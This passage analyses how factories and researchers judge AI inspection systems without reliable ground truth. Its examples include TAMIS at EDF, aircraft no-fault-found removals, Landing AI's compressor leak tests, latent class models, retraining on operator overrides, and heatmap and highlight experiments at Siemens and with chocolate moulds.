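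Averaging did much worse in another EDF study. In *From Benchmarks to Production*, Vautier, Caron and colleagues (2026) describe TAMIS, a system that checks the next day's production forecasts for EDF's thermal and hydroelectric plants. They tested it on 6,931 human-labelled days, 376 of them anomalous. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to the one used at Blayais. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of anomalous days.

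| Method | Mixed data | Hydroelectric | Thermal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 0.05 | about 0.11 | about 0.02 |
| Plain average of detectors | 0.147 | 0.209 | 0.033 |
| Best single detector | 0.792 | 0.596 | 0.462 |
| TAMIS | 0.837 | 0.585 | 0.555 |

TAMIS also combines detectors, but it learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each one. The comparison puts the plain average at a disadvantage, because the single detectors could also use labels when combining their scores for different features of a day. Still, the plain average barely beats guessing on the thermal data, so it can't serve as a proxy for a real event.

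Bad detectors can also outnumber good ones. In *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus*, Risca, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) ran four detectors on electrical data from an industrial loom. They measured how often each detector gave a faulty moment a higher score than a normal one, where guessing would give 50%. One detector did so 97.7% of the time, and the others 45.8%, 11.6% and 7.6%, so a simple majority vote would have been badly wrong. A combination that filtered out inconsistent results reached 99.5%, although the data contained only three faulty episodes.

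The loom's idle periods set off false alarms, as the Blayais shutdowns may have done, so the researchers added a rule that suppresses alarms when the machine is drawing no load. EDF could similarly suppress alarms during scheduled shutdowns, but this would also hide any real fault that occurred during one.

### What operators did with ranked alarms

Before TAMIS, the forecasting experts' main problem was the number of alarms. TAMIS ranks the forecasts by how abnormal they look and each day emails the experts only the highest-ranked ones. It describes each forecast by 20 features, such as the maximum, the number of missing values and the largest change between half-hours, and compares these features with three years of history.

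One of its two detectors uses a formula that an expert can check by hand:

score = 0.5^(K − 1) − r × 0.5^K.

K is the new value's rank counted from the nearer end of the historical values, so a new record has K = 1. For a record, r is the old range divided by the range that includes the new value. If a feature has always stayed between 0 and 100 and is now 125, r is 100 / 125 = 0.8 and the score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A value of 200 would score 0.75. The expert can see which feature broke its record and by how much, but still has to find out whether the forecast is wrong or the plant is about to run unusually.

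Experts told Vautier and colleagues that the daily report made it easier to decide which alarms to investigate. Operational teams said the features pointed to physical causes and helped them decide faster. Most of the remaining false alarms came from data unlike the training examples. The paper doesn't report how many alarms the experts confirmed or how much time they saved, so this feedback is weak evidence that their decisions improved.

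TAMIS is also retrained on the experts' verdicts, so it could learn to rank real but unconfirmed anomalies lower, much as the wafer filters could learn to discard real defects. Adding a few randomly chosen low-ranked forecasts to each report would help show whether this is happening.

### Units that pass their bench test

Aircraft mechanics often deal with unconfirmed alarms and call the result "no fault found". A warning appears in flight, a mechanic removes the suspected unit, and the unit passes its test in the workshop. Ungar points out in *Causes and Costs of No Fault Found Events* that the more electronics an aircraft monitors, the more likely a brief glitch is to trigger such a removal.

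Estimates of how often this happens vary. Aviation Week's *Fixing No Fault Found* reports that technicians can't reproduce nearly one in three avionics faults that pilots report. *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) reports that most avionics engineers put the rate at 30 to 50%. In British Airways' records for 1992, the rate was lower, at 13.8% of all unscheduled removals and 26.6% of avionics removals. The estimates differ partly because some counts include faults that mechanics couldn't reproduce on the aircraft, while others include only units that passed in the workshop.

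A unit can pass the test and still be faulty. Kirk Weber of equipment maker Rockwell Collins told Avionics Magazine (*Avoiding NFF*, 2005) that about 35% of the units arriving at its shops had no fault that the shops could find. He thought mechanics had removed up to two-thirds of these by mistake. He called the rest "NFF yet" (no fault found yet), because the fault was intermittent or the usual test had missed it. If two-thirds were removed by mistake, then of every 100 units that arrive, 65 fail the test, about 23 are sound, and about 12 have a fault that the test missed. The test would then find about 85% of faulty units, but about a third of the units that passed would be faulty.

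Mechanics remove working units for several reasons. Pilots at Delta reported failures of a radio messaging unit when the problem was an outage at a ground station. A flight computer may report a fault that another unit caused. Mechanics in a hurry sometimes replace two or three units to be sure of fixing one fault, so some of the units they remove will pass the test.

The workshop can also miss a real fault. A bench test may check only basic functions, or end before the unit gets hot enough to fail. Some faults appear only when the aircraft vibrates, flies at a certain angle or has been in the air for two hours. Others are in a connector that stays on the aircraft, so the pilot's report was correct but the unit works and passes the test.

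Airlines can get better evidence by setting the removed unit aside, flying with a spare, and watching for the same warning. If the warning returns, the removed unit was probably sound. Otherwise, it was probably faulty, although an intermittent fault may take many flights to reappear, and unplugging the old unit may have fixed a bad connector.

Maintenance records over a longer period can show whether the fault is in the unit or the aircraft. Collins and Delta track units by serial number, and Collins also tracks the aircraft they came from. If the warning follows a unit from one aircraft to another, the unit is the likely cause. If different units keep failing on the same aircraft, the aircraft's wiring or power supply is more likely to be the cause. Collins runs extra tests, including sudden temperature changes, on units that keep coming back. The industry has not agreed on when to call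 a unit "rogue", with some people setting the limit at three removals in a year and others at three in three months.

Some British aerospace engineers would prefer the term "fault not found" to "no fault found", because the second implies that there was probably nothing to find. A manufacturer of construction vehicles told Khan and colleagues that a new name would change nothing. The distinction matters most when a fault could endanger people. In 2005, an intermittent fault in a fuel sensor delayed a space shuttle launch by three weeks, and NASA returned the sensor to service without finding the cause. After studying faulty ignition units in Ford vehicles, Thomas and colleagues concluded that manufacturers should assume every returned safety-related part failed in use, even if it passes routine tests.

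## Compressor leak tests: sending disagreements to a third expert

A factory that tests thousands of compressors needs to settle disagreements faster than an airline, which can set a removed unit aside and wait to see whether the warning returns. Landing AI, a machine vision company led by Andrew Ng, built a refrigeration compressor maker a system that sent each disagreement to a third person.

The manufacturer fills each compressor with air and lowers it into a tank of water, and an inspector watches for bubbles, which indicate a leak. *Super-Human Quality Control*, an article in a newsletter from Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Landing AI pointed a camera at the tank and ran two models on the footage. One checked for bubbles and classified the compressor as sound or leaking. The other recorded the inspector's decision from the indicator lights that came on when the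 inspector sent the compressor to the good or bad pile.

When the two verdicts differed, an off-site expert watched the video and decided which was right. If the model was wrong about a familiar kind of bubble, the system added the case to the training data. Cases with unfamiliar bubbles, such as oddly shaped ones, went into the test data instead. The system retrained the model every week, ran the new version alongside the old one, and replaced the old one only if the new one did better.

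Some of the engineers' improvements dealt with causes of false flags. Metal beads left over from manufacturing looked like bubbles in a still picture, so the engineers converted three consecutive frames to greyscale and combined them as the red, green and blue channels of one image. A stationary bead has the same brightness in all three frames and appears grey, while a moving bubble appears in bright colours. They also put QR codes on the corners of the tank so that one model could detect when the camera was badly framed, and lit the water so that another could detect when it was too murky.

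### What five disagreements can show

Landing AI tested the system after two months of this work. In 50,000 cases where the model was confident, it disagreed with human experts five times and was right in four of them. In another 3% of cases, the model was too uncertain to decide, so people made the decision.

The article is undated, but DeepLearning.AI's page of posts about Landing AI lists it between items from 2021 and 2022. Ng led one of the companies involved and founded the other. No fuller report of the test appears to be public. The closest is *How AI is Improving Leak Detection in Manufacturing* (Bibireata, 2020), which describes the same kind of system but contains no test results. Bibireata was an engineer at Landing AI.

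Five disagreements are too few to show that the model is better than the experts, even though it was right in four of them. The 95% confidence interval for how often the model is right in such disagreements is roughly 28% to 99%. If the model and the experts were equally likely to be right, the model would still be right in at least four of five disagreements about 19% of the time.

The number of leaking compressors is also missing. Five disagreements would be very few if 500 of the 50,000 compressors leaked, but if only 20 did, the model and the experts could have disagreed about a quarter of them.

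The undecided cases could matter more than the disagreements. If 50,000 confident verdicts make up 97% of the total, the model left about 1,550 compressors for people to judge. These were presumably the hardest cases. If people got 2% of them wrong, that would be 31 errors, six times the number of disagreements in the test. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, warns in its statistical guidance that dropping undecided results usually makes a test's measured performance misleading. It suggests calculating the results twice, counting the undecided cases first as positive and then as negative.

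### Errors that nobody reviews

The expert saw only cases where the model and the inspector disagreed. If both missed a leak, the compressor was classed as good and nobody looked at the video again.

Suppose 20 compressors had leaks that both the model and the experts missed, perhaps because the bubbles rose behind the compressor. The test would still have recorded one error by the model and four by the experts, which makes the model look four times as reliable, when the true totals would be 21 and 24. Shared errors add equally to both totals, so reviewing disagreements can show who makes fewer errors but not how many either makes.

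Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. The FDA advises against using it to calculate sensitivity or specificity, even if the third test is always right. If the third test can also be wrong, its results may provide little or no useful information. Landing AI's off-site expert judged the same video as the model, so neither could see a bubble outside the picture. Helium testing, which Bibireata mentions as another way to find leaks, would have provided new evidence.

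The remedy is to check some of the cases in which everyone agreed. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) gives an invented example with 3,000 medical samples. A new test and an imperfect older test divide the samples into four groups: both positive, both negative, and two groups in which only one test is positive. A perfect third test on 200 randomly chosen samples from each group shows that 5% of the "both positive" samples are healthy and 15% of the "both negative" samples are diseased.

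| How the researchers judge the new test | Its apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Compare it with the older test only | 90.0% |
| Correct the disagreements and assume all agreements are right | 98.6% |
| Sample all four groups | 95.6% |

The middle figure is not in the paper but follows from the example's numbers. Correcting only the disagreements changes the estimate from too low to too high. The four samples need 800 uses of the perfect test, while checking the new test directly would need about 1,450 for the same precision.

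Leaks are much rarer than the disease in that example, so a factory needs larger samples. If it ran helium tests on 3,000 randomly chosen compressors that both the model and the inspector had passed, and found no leaks, it could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such compressors leaked. That could still mean up to 50 missed leaks among 50,000 compressors, ten times the number of disagreements.

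### Estimating accuracy without ground truth

Sometimes a factory has no better test to settle disagreements between two tests. In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that it may still be possible to estimate the accuracy of both tests from the pattern of their agreements and disagreements. Their method is called a latent class model because the true state of each part is hidden.

Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain the method by comparing the number of independent counts with the number of unknowns. Two tests divide a population into four groups, but if the total is fixed, only three of the counts can vary freely. Two populations therefore provide six independent counts, which matches the six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the share of each population that has the disease.

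In a factory, the tests could be a machine and an expert, and the populations could be two production lines. Write π for a line's defect rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false alarm rate, which is 1 − specificity. For each line,

both flag = π × s_machine × s_expert + (1 − π) × f_machine × f_expert

only the machine flags = π × s_machine × (1 − s_expert) + (1 − π) × f_machine × (1 − f_expert)

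only the expert flags = π × (1 − s_machine) × s_expert + (1 − π) × (1 − f_machine) × f_expert.

The first half of each equation counts defective parts and the second half counts sound ones. Suppose each line makes 10,000 parts, and the machine and the expert judge them all separately.

| Verdict | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the part | 765 | 2,910 |
| Only the machine flags it | 1,035 | 1,290 |
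| Only the expert flags it | 485 | 590 |
| Neither flags it | 7,715 | 5,210 |

The machine flags 18% of the parts on line A and 42% on line B. The expert flags 12.5% and 35%, and both flag 7.65% and 29.1%. If the lines differ only in their defect rates, each of these shares lies on a straight line as the defect rate changes. Setting t = 0 for line A and t = 1 for line B gives

machine flags = 0.18 + 0.24t

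expert flags = 0.125 + 0.225t

both flag = 0.0765 + 0.2145t.

If every part on a line is defective, or every part is sound, and the machine and the expert err independently, then the share of parts that both flag is the product of the shares that each flags. Setting the third expression equal to the product of the other two gives a quadratic equation with solutions t = 3 and t = −1/3.

At t = 3, the machine flags 90% of parts and the expert flags 80%. At t = −1/3, they flag 10% and 5%. If both are more likely to flag defective parts than sound ones, the first pair are their sensitivities and the second pair are their false alarm rates. Line A is a tenth of the way from the all-sound line to the all-defective line, and line B is four tenths of the way, so their defect rates are 10% and 40%. The factory has estimated all six unknowns without knowing the true state of any part.

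Real counts also vary by chance, so the estimates need uncertainty ranges. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly when the two populations have similar disease rates. Two lines with defect rates of 0.5% and 0.6% would be almost useless for this purpose.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the lines have different defect rates, that the machine and the expert are each as accurate on one line as on the other, and that their errors are independent once the true state of the part is known. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of livestock in Tanzania, supported the assumption of equal accuracy by noting that the two groups of animals were mostly of the same breeds and that the laboratories followed common procedures. A factory would have to make a similar case about its cameras, its lighting and the size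 of the defects on each line. If line B produces bigger leaks, the machine and the expert will probably both find a larger share of the leaks on that line.

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. Suppose a fifth of all defects are invisible to both the machine and the expert, so both flag those parts only as often as sound ones. Line A then has 1,250 defective parts instead of 1,000, and line B has 5,000 instead of 4,000, but the table of verdicts is the same. The method still estimates a sensitivity of 90% for the machine and 80% for the expert, while the true figures are 74% and 65%.

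No analysis of those counts can tell the two situations apart. The FDA makes the same criticism of latent class models, since different models can fit the data equally well but give very different sensitivities. It recommends reporting results under a range of assumptions.

Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, apply the method to machine learning and describe independence as easy to check with a statistical test of fit. But with two tests and two populations, estimating the six unknowns uses all six counts, leaving none to check the fit. Statisticians can add terms for correlated errors, but each is another unknown. According to Lewis and Torgerson, estimating it requires more tests or populations.

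They also argue that two tests can plausibly be independent only if they rest on different biology, such as looking at an organ and searching a sample for DNA. For compressors, a camera and a helium detector would be a better pair than a camera and a person watching the same tank. Slote and Lee trained their two models on different columns of the data. This should make the models' errors less alike, but it can't help if a defect leaves no trace in any column.

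Training a machine on an expert's labels makes the problem worse. An expert who misses hairline cracks labels those parts sound, and the machine learns that such cracks are normal. The machine and the expert then tend to miss the same cracks, and the method counts their agreement as evidence that the parts are sound. Landing AI had corrected its model every week for two months using an expert's judgments, so some of the model's agreement with experts in the final test may have come from imitation.

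### Combining many raters

Dawid and Skene published a method for larger groups of raters in 1979, a year before Hui and Walter's paper. It estimates how reliable each rater is and how likely each part is to be defective, using each estimate to improve the other.

The calculation can start by provisionally accepting the majority vote on each part. It counts how often each rater agrees with those verdicts, separately for parts called defective and parts called sound. It then estimates the probability that each part is defective, giving more weight to raters who seem more reliable, and uses those probabilities to recalculate the raters' error rates. These two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. This is an example of the expectation-maximization algorithm, a standard way to fit models with hidden categories.

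Suppose one rater flags 90% of defective parts and 10% of sound ones, while two others each flag 60% and 40%. The good rater flags a part and the other two pass it. If the part had a 50% chance of being defective beforehand, the odds become

(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.40 / 0.60) × (0.40 / 0.60) = 4,

or an 80% chance of a defect. A majority vote would have passed the part.

Correlated errors can reverse this advantage. If two inspectors had the same teacher and a model learned from their labels, all three may miss the same hairline cracks. An ultrasonic tester who reports those cracks will be in the minority each time. The algorithm may then count the reports as false alarms and give less weight to the only rater who is right. A fourth rater therefore helps most if it uses a different kind of evidence. Results from a few parts that the factory has cut open can also keep the estimates from depending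 only on agreement among raters.

### Inspectors who see the flag first

Landing AI's system recorded the inspector's verdict separately from the model's. Two newer systems at US weapons laboratories show inspectors the machine's flag before they decide.

Sandia National Laboratories uses an anomaly detector to inspect ceramic parts for nuclear weapons. Buntz (2026), in *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections*, reports that inspectors used to spend up to an hour on each part, searching every surface through a microscope for cracks, chips and voids. The new system photographs the surface and scans the inside with sound. The detector then divides the images into small patches and compares them with patterns it has learned. In a web app, operators see the original image beside the detector's overlay, with the most suspicious results first. They can confirm the finding,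 override it or add a label such as "crack".

The operator makes the final decision. If neither the software nor the operator can tell what an anomaly is, Sandia takes the part off the line for manual examination or an engineering review. Like Pratt & Whitney's old procedure, this rule doesn't help when an operator is wrongly sure that a flagged anomaly is harmless.

Sandia aims to find more than 99% of defects and cut inspection time to minutes, but Buntz gives no measured result for the new system. Training an operator now takes about a week instead of one or two years. New operators may therefore have little experience judging ceramics without the overlay, which could make it harder for them to recognise when the software is wrong.

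The other system, described in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026), comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory and several partners. The researchers tested 19 anomaly detectors on images of BowTie parts, which have shiny metal surfaces and sometimes microscopic defects. They then built a tool in which a heatmap shows roughly where a defect may be and a second program draws its boundary. The inspector can accept, reject or adjust the marked region, then separately confirm the verdict on the whole image. Previously, inspectors viewed the images in one program and typed their decisions into a spreadsheet, which did not record where the defect was.

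Showing operators where to look should help them find defects they would otherwise overlook, but the factory loses their independent opinion. If an operator confirms a flag, nobody knows whether the operator would have found the defect alone, so the counts can't be used in a Hui-Walter calculation.

It also becomes easy to overstate the software's performance. If operators record only defects that the software flagged, its sensitivity appears to be 100% because the records contain none of the defects it missed. For medical studies, the FDA advises researchers not to judge a new test against a diagnosis that partly depends on that test.

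### When overrides become training labels

Both laboratories save the operators' decisions to train later versions of their software. This corrects the software when the operators are right, but it can also teach the software to miss the same defects the operators missed.

Suppose 100 ceramic parts contain faint cracks that look much alike. The software flags 90 of them. Operators confirm 36 and override the other 54, mistaking the cracks for harmless scratches. The ten unflagged parts also go into the records as sound. The new training data contain 36 faint cracks labelled "crack" and 64 labelled "sound".

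A new model that learned these labels accurately would give such a mark a 36% chance of being a crack. If it flagged only marks that were more likely than not to be cracks, it would flag none of these marks. The operators recognised 40% of the cracks they were shown, but the retrained model would find none. The override rate would also fall, so the change would look like an improvement. The filters for chip wafers carry a similar risk.

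New inspectors could learn to miss the same defects. Szklarzewski and colleagues suggest using their tool to compare trainees' decisions with cases that experts have reviewed. A trainee who correctly reports a crack that the experts missed would be marked wrong. After enough of these corrections, the trainee's decisions would match those of the experts and the software.

Removing people from the labeling process doesn't solve the problem. In *Trimming the Risk* (2024), researchers from Polytechnique Montréal and the company Sycodal retrained inspection models on labels the models had produced themselves, after filtering out unreliable ones. On glass bottles and prints on popsicle sticks, less than 9% of the wrong labels got through the filter, and performance on production data rose by up to 14%. The remaining wrong labels could still do a lot of harm if most of them concerned one type of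 defect that the model confidently calls normal, though they would do little if they were scattered at random.

### Finding the blind spots

Szklarzewski and colleagues used their 19 detectors to look for mistakes in the training labels. They ran each detector on the images of supposedly good parts it was trained on. Any image that six or more detectors flagged became a candidate for expert review but kept its original label.

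When the researchers removed those images and retrained the ten detectors that did best on one group of parts, the results were mixed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one detector's score rose from 0.50 to 0.76 on a second group, while another's fell from 0.69 to 0.36 on a third. The paper does not report how many images the detectors marked or how many of those images had defects, so the scores don't show that the labels were wrong. The scores also depended on inspectors' labels, and the test for the second group included only ten defective parts.

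The audit may also have missed some bad labels, because each detector was trained on the images it checked. A detector that stores examples of normal parts could match a mislabelled part to the stored copy of the same image and classify it as normal. Checking each image with a detector that was not trained on it would avoid this.

Blind re-review tests the operators more directly. A second expert examines a mix of overridden flags, confirmed flags and ordinary images, without seeing the software's overlay or the first verdict. If the second expert finds cracks in many of the overridden images, the overrides are not safe to use as labels. But both experts can make the same mistake, so some of the parts should also be checked with another instrument or cut open.

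Random audits must include parts that nobody flagged. The next table gives invented results for one month and 10,000 parts. It assumes that every confirmed flag is a real defect and that cutting parts open reveals every defect.

| Group | Parts | Cut open | Defective when cut | Estimated defects in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag confirmed | 200 | 0 | none cut | 200 |
| Flag overridden | 100 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
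| No flag | 9,700 | 300 | 3 | 97 |

According to the operators' records, the software flagged all 200 defects. The audit suggests that there were about 317 defects and that the software flagged 220 of them, or 69%. An audit of overridden flags alone would have found only about 20 of the 117 defects missing from the records. The 69% estimate is rough because it relies on three defects found in 300 unflagged parts, and the whole unflagged group could contain anywhere from about 20 to 280. The software's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from about 44% to 92%, even before allowing for uncertainty about the overridden flags.

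Without audits like these, operators would get as little feedback on their decisions as the fan blade inspectors at Pratt & Whitney. A cheaper check is to mix parts with known defects into the operators' normal work. Sandia already makes such parts to test its software on rare defects, sometimes by hitting a ceramic part with a hammer or drawing marks on it. If operators override the flags on these parts, they are dismissing real damage. However, a hammer crack may be easier to see than one formed during manufacturing.

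A factory can also keep an old version of the software, as Landing AI did to compare each new model with the previous one. The most useful parts to examine are those that the old version flags and the retrained version passes. If most of them are sound, retraining has removed false alarms. If many are defective, the software has probably learned from the operators' mistakes, and the factory should correct those labels before training the next version.

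## Electronics and chocolate: do highlighted regions help people judge the AI?

The inspection tools at Sandia and Los Alamos mark the part of an image where the software detects a possible defect. These markings are a form of explainable AI, methods meant to help people understand how a model reached its output. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving inspectors such markings as hints about where a defect may be.

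A highlighted region could help an inspector find a defect and recognise a false flag. It could also make a false flag more convincing, or lead the inspector to dismiss a correct flag because the highlighted spot looks fine. Two research teams have tested these possibilities on factory tasks, one with circuit boards at Siemens and the other with pictures of chocolate bars in a laboratory.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

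*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, with 56 employees who knew the products and the inspection task. The researchers randomly assigned half the employees to see a quality score for each circuit board, and the other half to see the same score with a heatmap.

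Everyone judged the same 200 photographs, 28 of which showed boards with defects such as missing, wrong or faulty components. They also had a reference photograph of a faultless board. They had 35 minutes to approve or reject all the boards, or about ten seconds per board. The researchers excluded six people who ran out of time, one who approved every board, and one who did far worse than the rest of the group. That left 9,600 decisions by 48 workers, 22 with the score alone and 26 with the heatmap.

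The software was an anomaly detector trained on photographs of 200 other boards, all faultless. It gave each new photograph a score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 suggested a defect. Bright colours on the heatmap marked the places that differed most from a faultless board. The researchers warned the workers that the software could make mistakes but did not say how often. The software made five mistakes, flagging three faultless boards and passing two defective ones.

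The table compares the average worker in each group with the software alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 50%. The board counts in the last two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

| Measure | Score only | Score and heatmap | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Share of defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
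| Defective boards passed, out of 28 | about 5 | about 2 | 2 |
| Sound boards rejected, out of 172 | about 8 | fewer than 1 | 3 |

Workers who saw only the score would have done better by always following it. With the heatmap, 19 of the 26 workers did better than the software. They found no more defects than the software on average, but they rejected fewer sound boards. Both groups spent about five seconds on each board.

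This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, used real products and experienced staff, and changed only one thing between the groups. With the eight excluded people included, the gain in balanced accuracy was 8.1 percentage points instead of 7.7. Siemens helped fund the work, though according to the paper the funders had no control over it.

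The factory experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show how well the workers would have done alone. The researchers added one when they repeated the task with 430 people recruited online. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the heatmap. The heatmap helped people with no experience of the products, but they still did worse than the software alone.

### Who was right when people overruled the AI

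Overruling the software helps only when its output is wrong. Siemens workers who saw the heatmap overruled 96.9% of the software's wrong outputs, compared with 86.4% for workers who saw only the score. They also overruled fewer of its correct outputs, 1.4% versus 6.5%.

The figures for wrong outputs come from only five photographs and represent 126 of 130 decisions with the heatmap and 95 of 110 without it. The average worker made between ten and eleven fewer mistakes with the heatmap, about ten of them on boards that the software had judged correctly. The heatmap therefore helped mainly by making workers less likely to overrule the software when it was right.

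Senoner and colleagues found a different pattern in a second experiment, in which 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Seven of the X-rays showed lesions, and the AI was wrong about five of the 50. Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists with and without heatmaps both recognised 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms on healthy lungs. But those with heatmaps overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong outputs, compared with 57.7% for those without.

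The next table shows how often each group overruled the AI. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often the person was right to do so.

| Group | Wrong outputs overruled | Correct outputs overruled | Person right when overruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens workers, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 25% |
| Siemens workers, heatmap | 96.9% | 1.4% | 64% |
| Online participants, score only | 65.8% | 7.1% | 19% |
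| Online participants, heatmap | 79.1% | 4.8% | 30% |
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| Radiologists, heatmap | 50.8% | 17.9% | 24% |

Without a heatmap, experienced Siemens workers were wrong in about three-quarters of their disagreements with the AI. They were good at noticing its mistakes, but it made so few that most disagreements were about boards it had judged correctly. If the AI made more mistakes, the workers would be right in a larger share of disagreements.

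The heatmap seems to have made the radiologists more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. This still reduced their errors, because 45 of the 50 outputs were correct. On average, each radiologist overruled about four fewer correct outputs and accepted 0.3 more wrong ones. The difference on wrong outputs could be due to chance, since it is only seven percentage points and comes from five X-rays.

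A person who distrusts all AI will overrule many wrong outputs, so doing this is not by itself a sign of good judgement. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, a 2026 study of misleading advice, reports this problem. In a task about art, misleading advice cut participants' accuracy from 51% to 34%, and those who coped best with it tended to do worse when the AI was right. In a dermatology task for professionals, misleading advice lowered accuracy less, from 51% to 44%.

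A difference between the tasks may explain why heatmaps helped the Siemens workers, but not the radiologists, to catch wrong outputs. Faultless boards of the same type look alike, so a worker could compare the coloured area with the reference photograph to see whether anything differed. Healthy lungs, however, vary from patient to patient. Unlike the Siemens heatmaps, the X-ray heatmaps showed which regions had most influenced a neural network's output, and a radiologist has no reference picture for checking that.

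### Red boxes on chocolate

The five mistakes at Siemens were too few to show how different kinds of error affect people. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) controlled the errors by simulating the AI, writing its verdicts and placing its highlights by hand.

Thirty people from a participant pool at Dresden University of Technology took part in each of two experiments. They looked at pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. Before each picture, a message gave the AI's verdict on the mould. In one block of trials they got only this message, while in another a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty".

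The first experiment used six kinds of fault, including air bubbles, hairs and fractures. Some were much harder to see than others, with error rates from 4% for bubbles to 45% for fractures. The second experiment used only fractures, on an evenly lit mould, and had 150 pictures in each block instead of 90. In both experiments, two-thirds of the moulds had a fault.

The AI produced five kinds of output. The most unusual was a correct verdict with a misplaced box, where the mould was faulty but the box marked an intact bar. The table gives the share of each kind and the percentage of participants' decisions that were wrong. In the block without boxes, the "misplaced box" pictures came with only the correct verdict.

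| AI output | Share of pictures | Errors in experiment 1, without and with boxes | Errors in experiment 2, without and with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault reported, box correct | 47% | 19.3% → 5.0% | 32.7% → 1.9% |
| Fault reported, box misplaced | 10% | 17.2% → 27.4% | 29.3% → 54.1% |
| Fault missed, no box | 10% | 23.3% → 25.9% | 43.1% → 50.9% |
| Sound mould passed, no box | 23% | 1.9% → 1.1% | 2.8% → 2.2% |
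| Sound mould flagged, box on intact bar | 10% | 7.9% → 8.1% | 9.5% → 6.7% |

Only the changes in the first two rows were statistically significant. Across all the pictures, boxes reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second. They also made people faster. In the first experiment, participants made about as many errors when they saw only the AI's verdict, without boxes showing where to look, as when they had no AI.

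### Why a misplaced box hid the real fault

Müller and colleagues tracked participants' eyes to find out why misplaced boxes caused errors. In the second experiment, people searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds when they saw a misplaced box, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the real fault in 53.6% of trials with a misplaced box, compared with 74.9% with no box. The first experiment showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

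Participants seem to have checked the box, found an intact bar, and concluded that the AI was wrong about the whole mould, because they assumed the box showed the AI's only reason for its verdict. Blind trust in the AI doesn't explain this mistake, since anyone who accepted its verdict without looking would have correctly answered "faulty".

An intact bar inside the box was weak evidence that the mould was sound. In the second experiment, each block with boxes had 15 faulty moulds with a misplaced box and 15 sound moulds with a false flag, so when the boxed bar was intact, there was a 50% chance of a fault elsewhere. The participants did not know these frequencies, and nobody had told them that a correct verdict could come with a wrong highlight.

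The same shortcut worked well for false flags. In the second experiment, participants answered one second faster with boxes and made no more errors than without them. They could not tell a false flag from a misplaced box without searching the other 80 bars.

Müller and colleagues compare this with an AI that recognises a dog in a photograph but highlights the grass. A person would still accept that the animal is a dog, because the dog is easy to see. In the chocolate task, checking the AI's verdict independently took a lot of effort, so people may have checked only the evidence the box marked. The researchers suggest this may have been a sensible way to save effort.

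They also argue that the participants did not rely too much on the AI. People who saw a misplaced box made about as many errors as those who saw no box because the AI had missed the fault, and they did not start accepting false flags. The researchers doubt that finding one bad bar among several hundred is worth much effort. That may be true for chocolate, but missing a crack in a fan blade is far worse than searching for a few extra seconds. For both products, a misplaced highlight can make an inspector dismiss a correct flag.

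Earlier research found similar effects outside factories. According to Müller and colleagues, markings on healthy tissue in mammograms led readers to conclude that patients with cancer were cancer-free. In another radiology study, complete circles around suspected tumours, compared with broken circles, helped readers find tumours inside them but made them worse at finding tumours outside. Müller's group also tested moulds with several faults, only some of which were highlighted. A few participants stopped looking for more faults after finding a highlighted one.

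Boxes still prevented more errors than they caused. At the error rates in the second experiment, people would miss more faults with boxes than without only if more than 55% of the boxes on faulty moulds were misplaced. This assumes that people would keep treating the boxes the same way, although they would probably trust them less if more of them were wrong.

The average could still hide a serious problem. Suppose software highlights 95% of defects correctly but always misplaces the highlight for one rare kind of crack. Inspectors would find more defects overall but fewer of those cracks. The chocolate experiments could not show this, because the researchers spread the types of fault evenly across the kinds of AI output.

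### Why the factory results look different

The Siemens heatmaps improved decisions even when the software was wrong, while the chocolate boxes did harm in one situation, when the verdict was correct but the box was in the wrong place. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Senoner and colleagues did not separately count how often a correct verdict came with a heatmap on the wrong component. If that happened on one or two of the 200 boards, the effect would hardly show in the average.

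Errors were also much rarer at Siemens. The software's verdict was wrong on 2.5% of the boards, whereas 30% of the simulated AI's outputs had a wrong verdict or a misplaced box. More frequent errors may reduce the benefit of correct highlights by lowering people's trust. Senoner and colleagues suggest this as a reason why explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points in an earlier medical study. Participants in that study were also shown AI that was deliberately biased.

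The Siemens workers had about twice as much time per picture, and they had a reference photograph. If the coloured component looked normal, they could still compare the rest of the board with it. In the second chocolate experiment, participants could not look at an intact mould during a trial.

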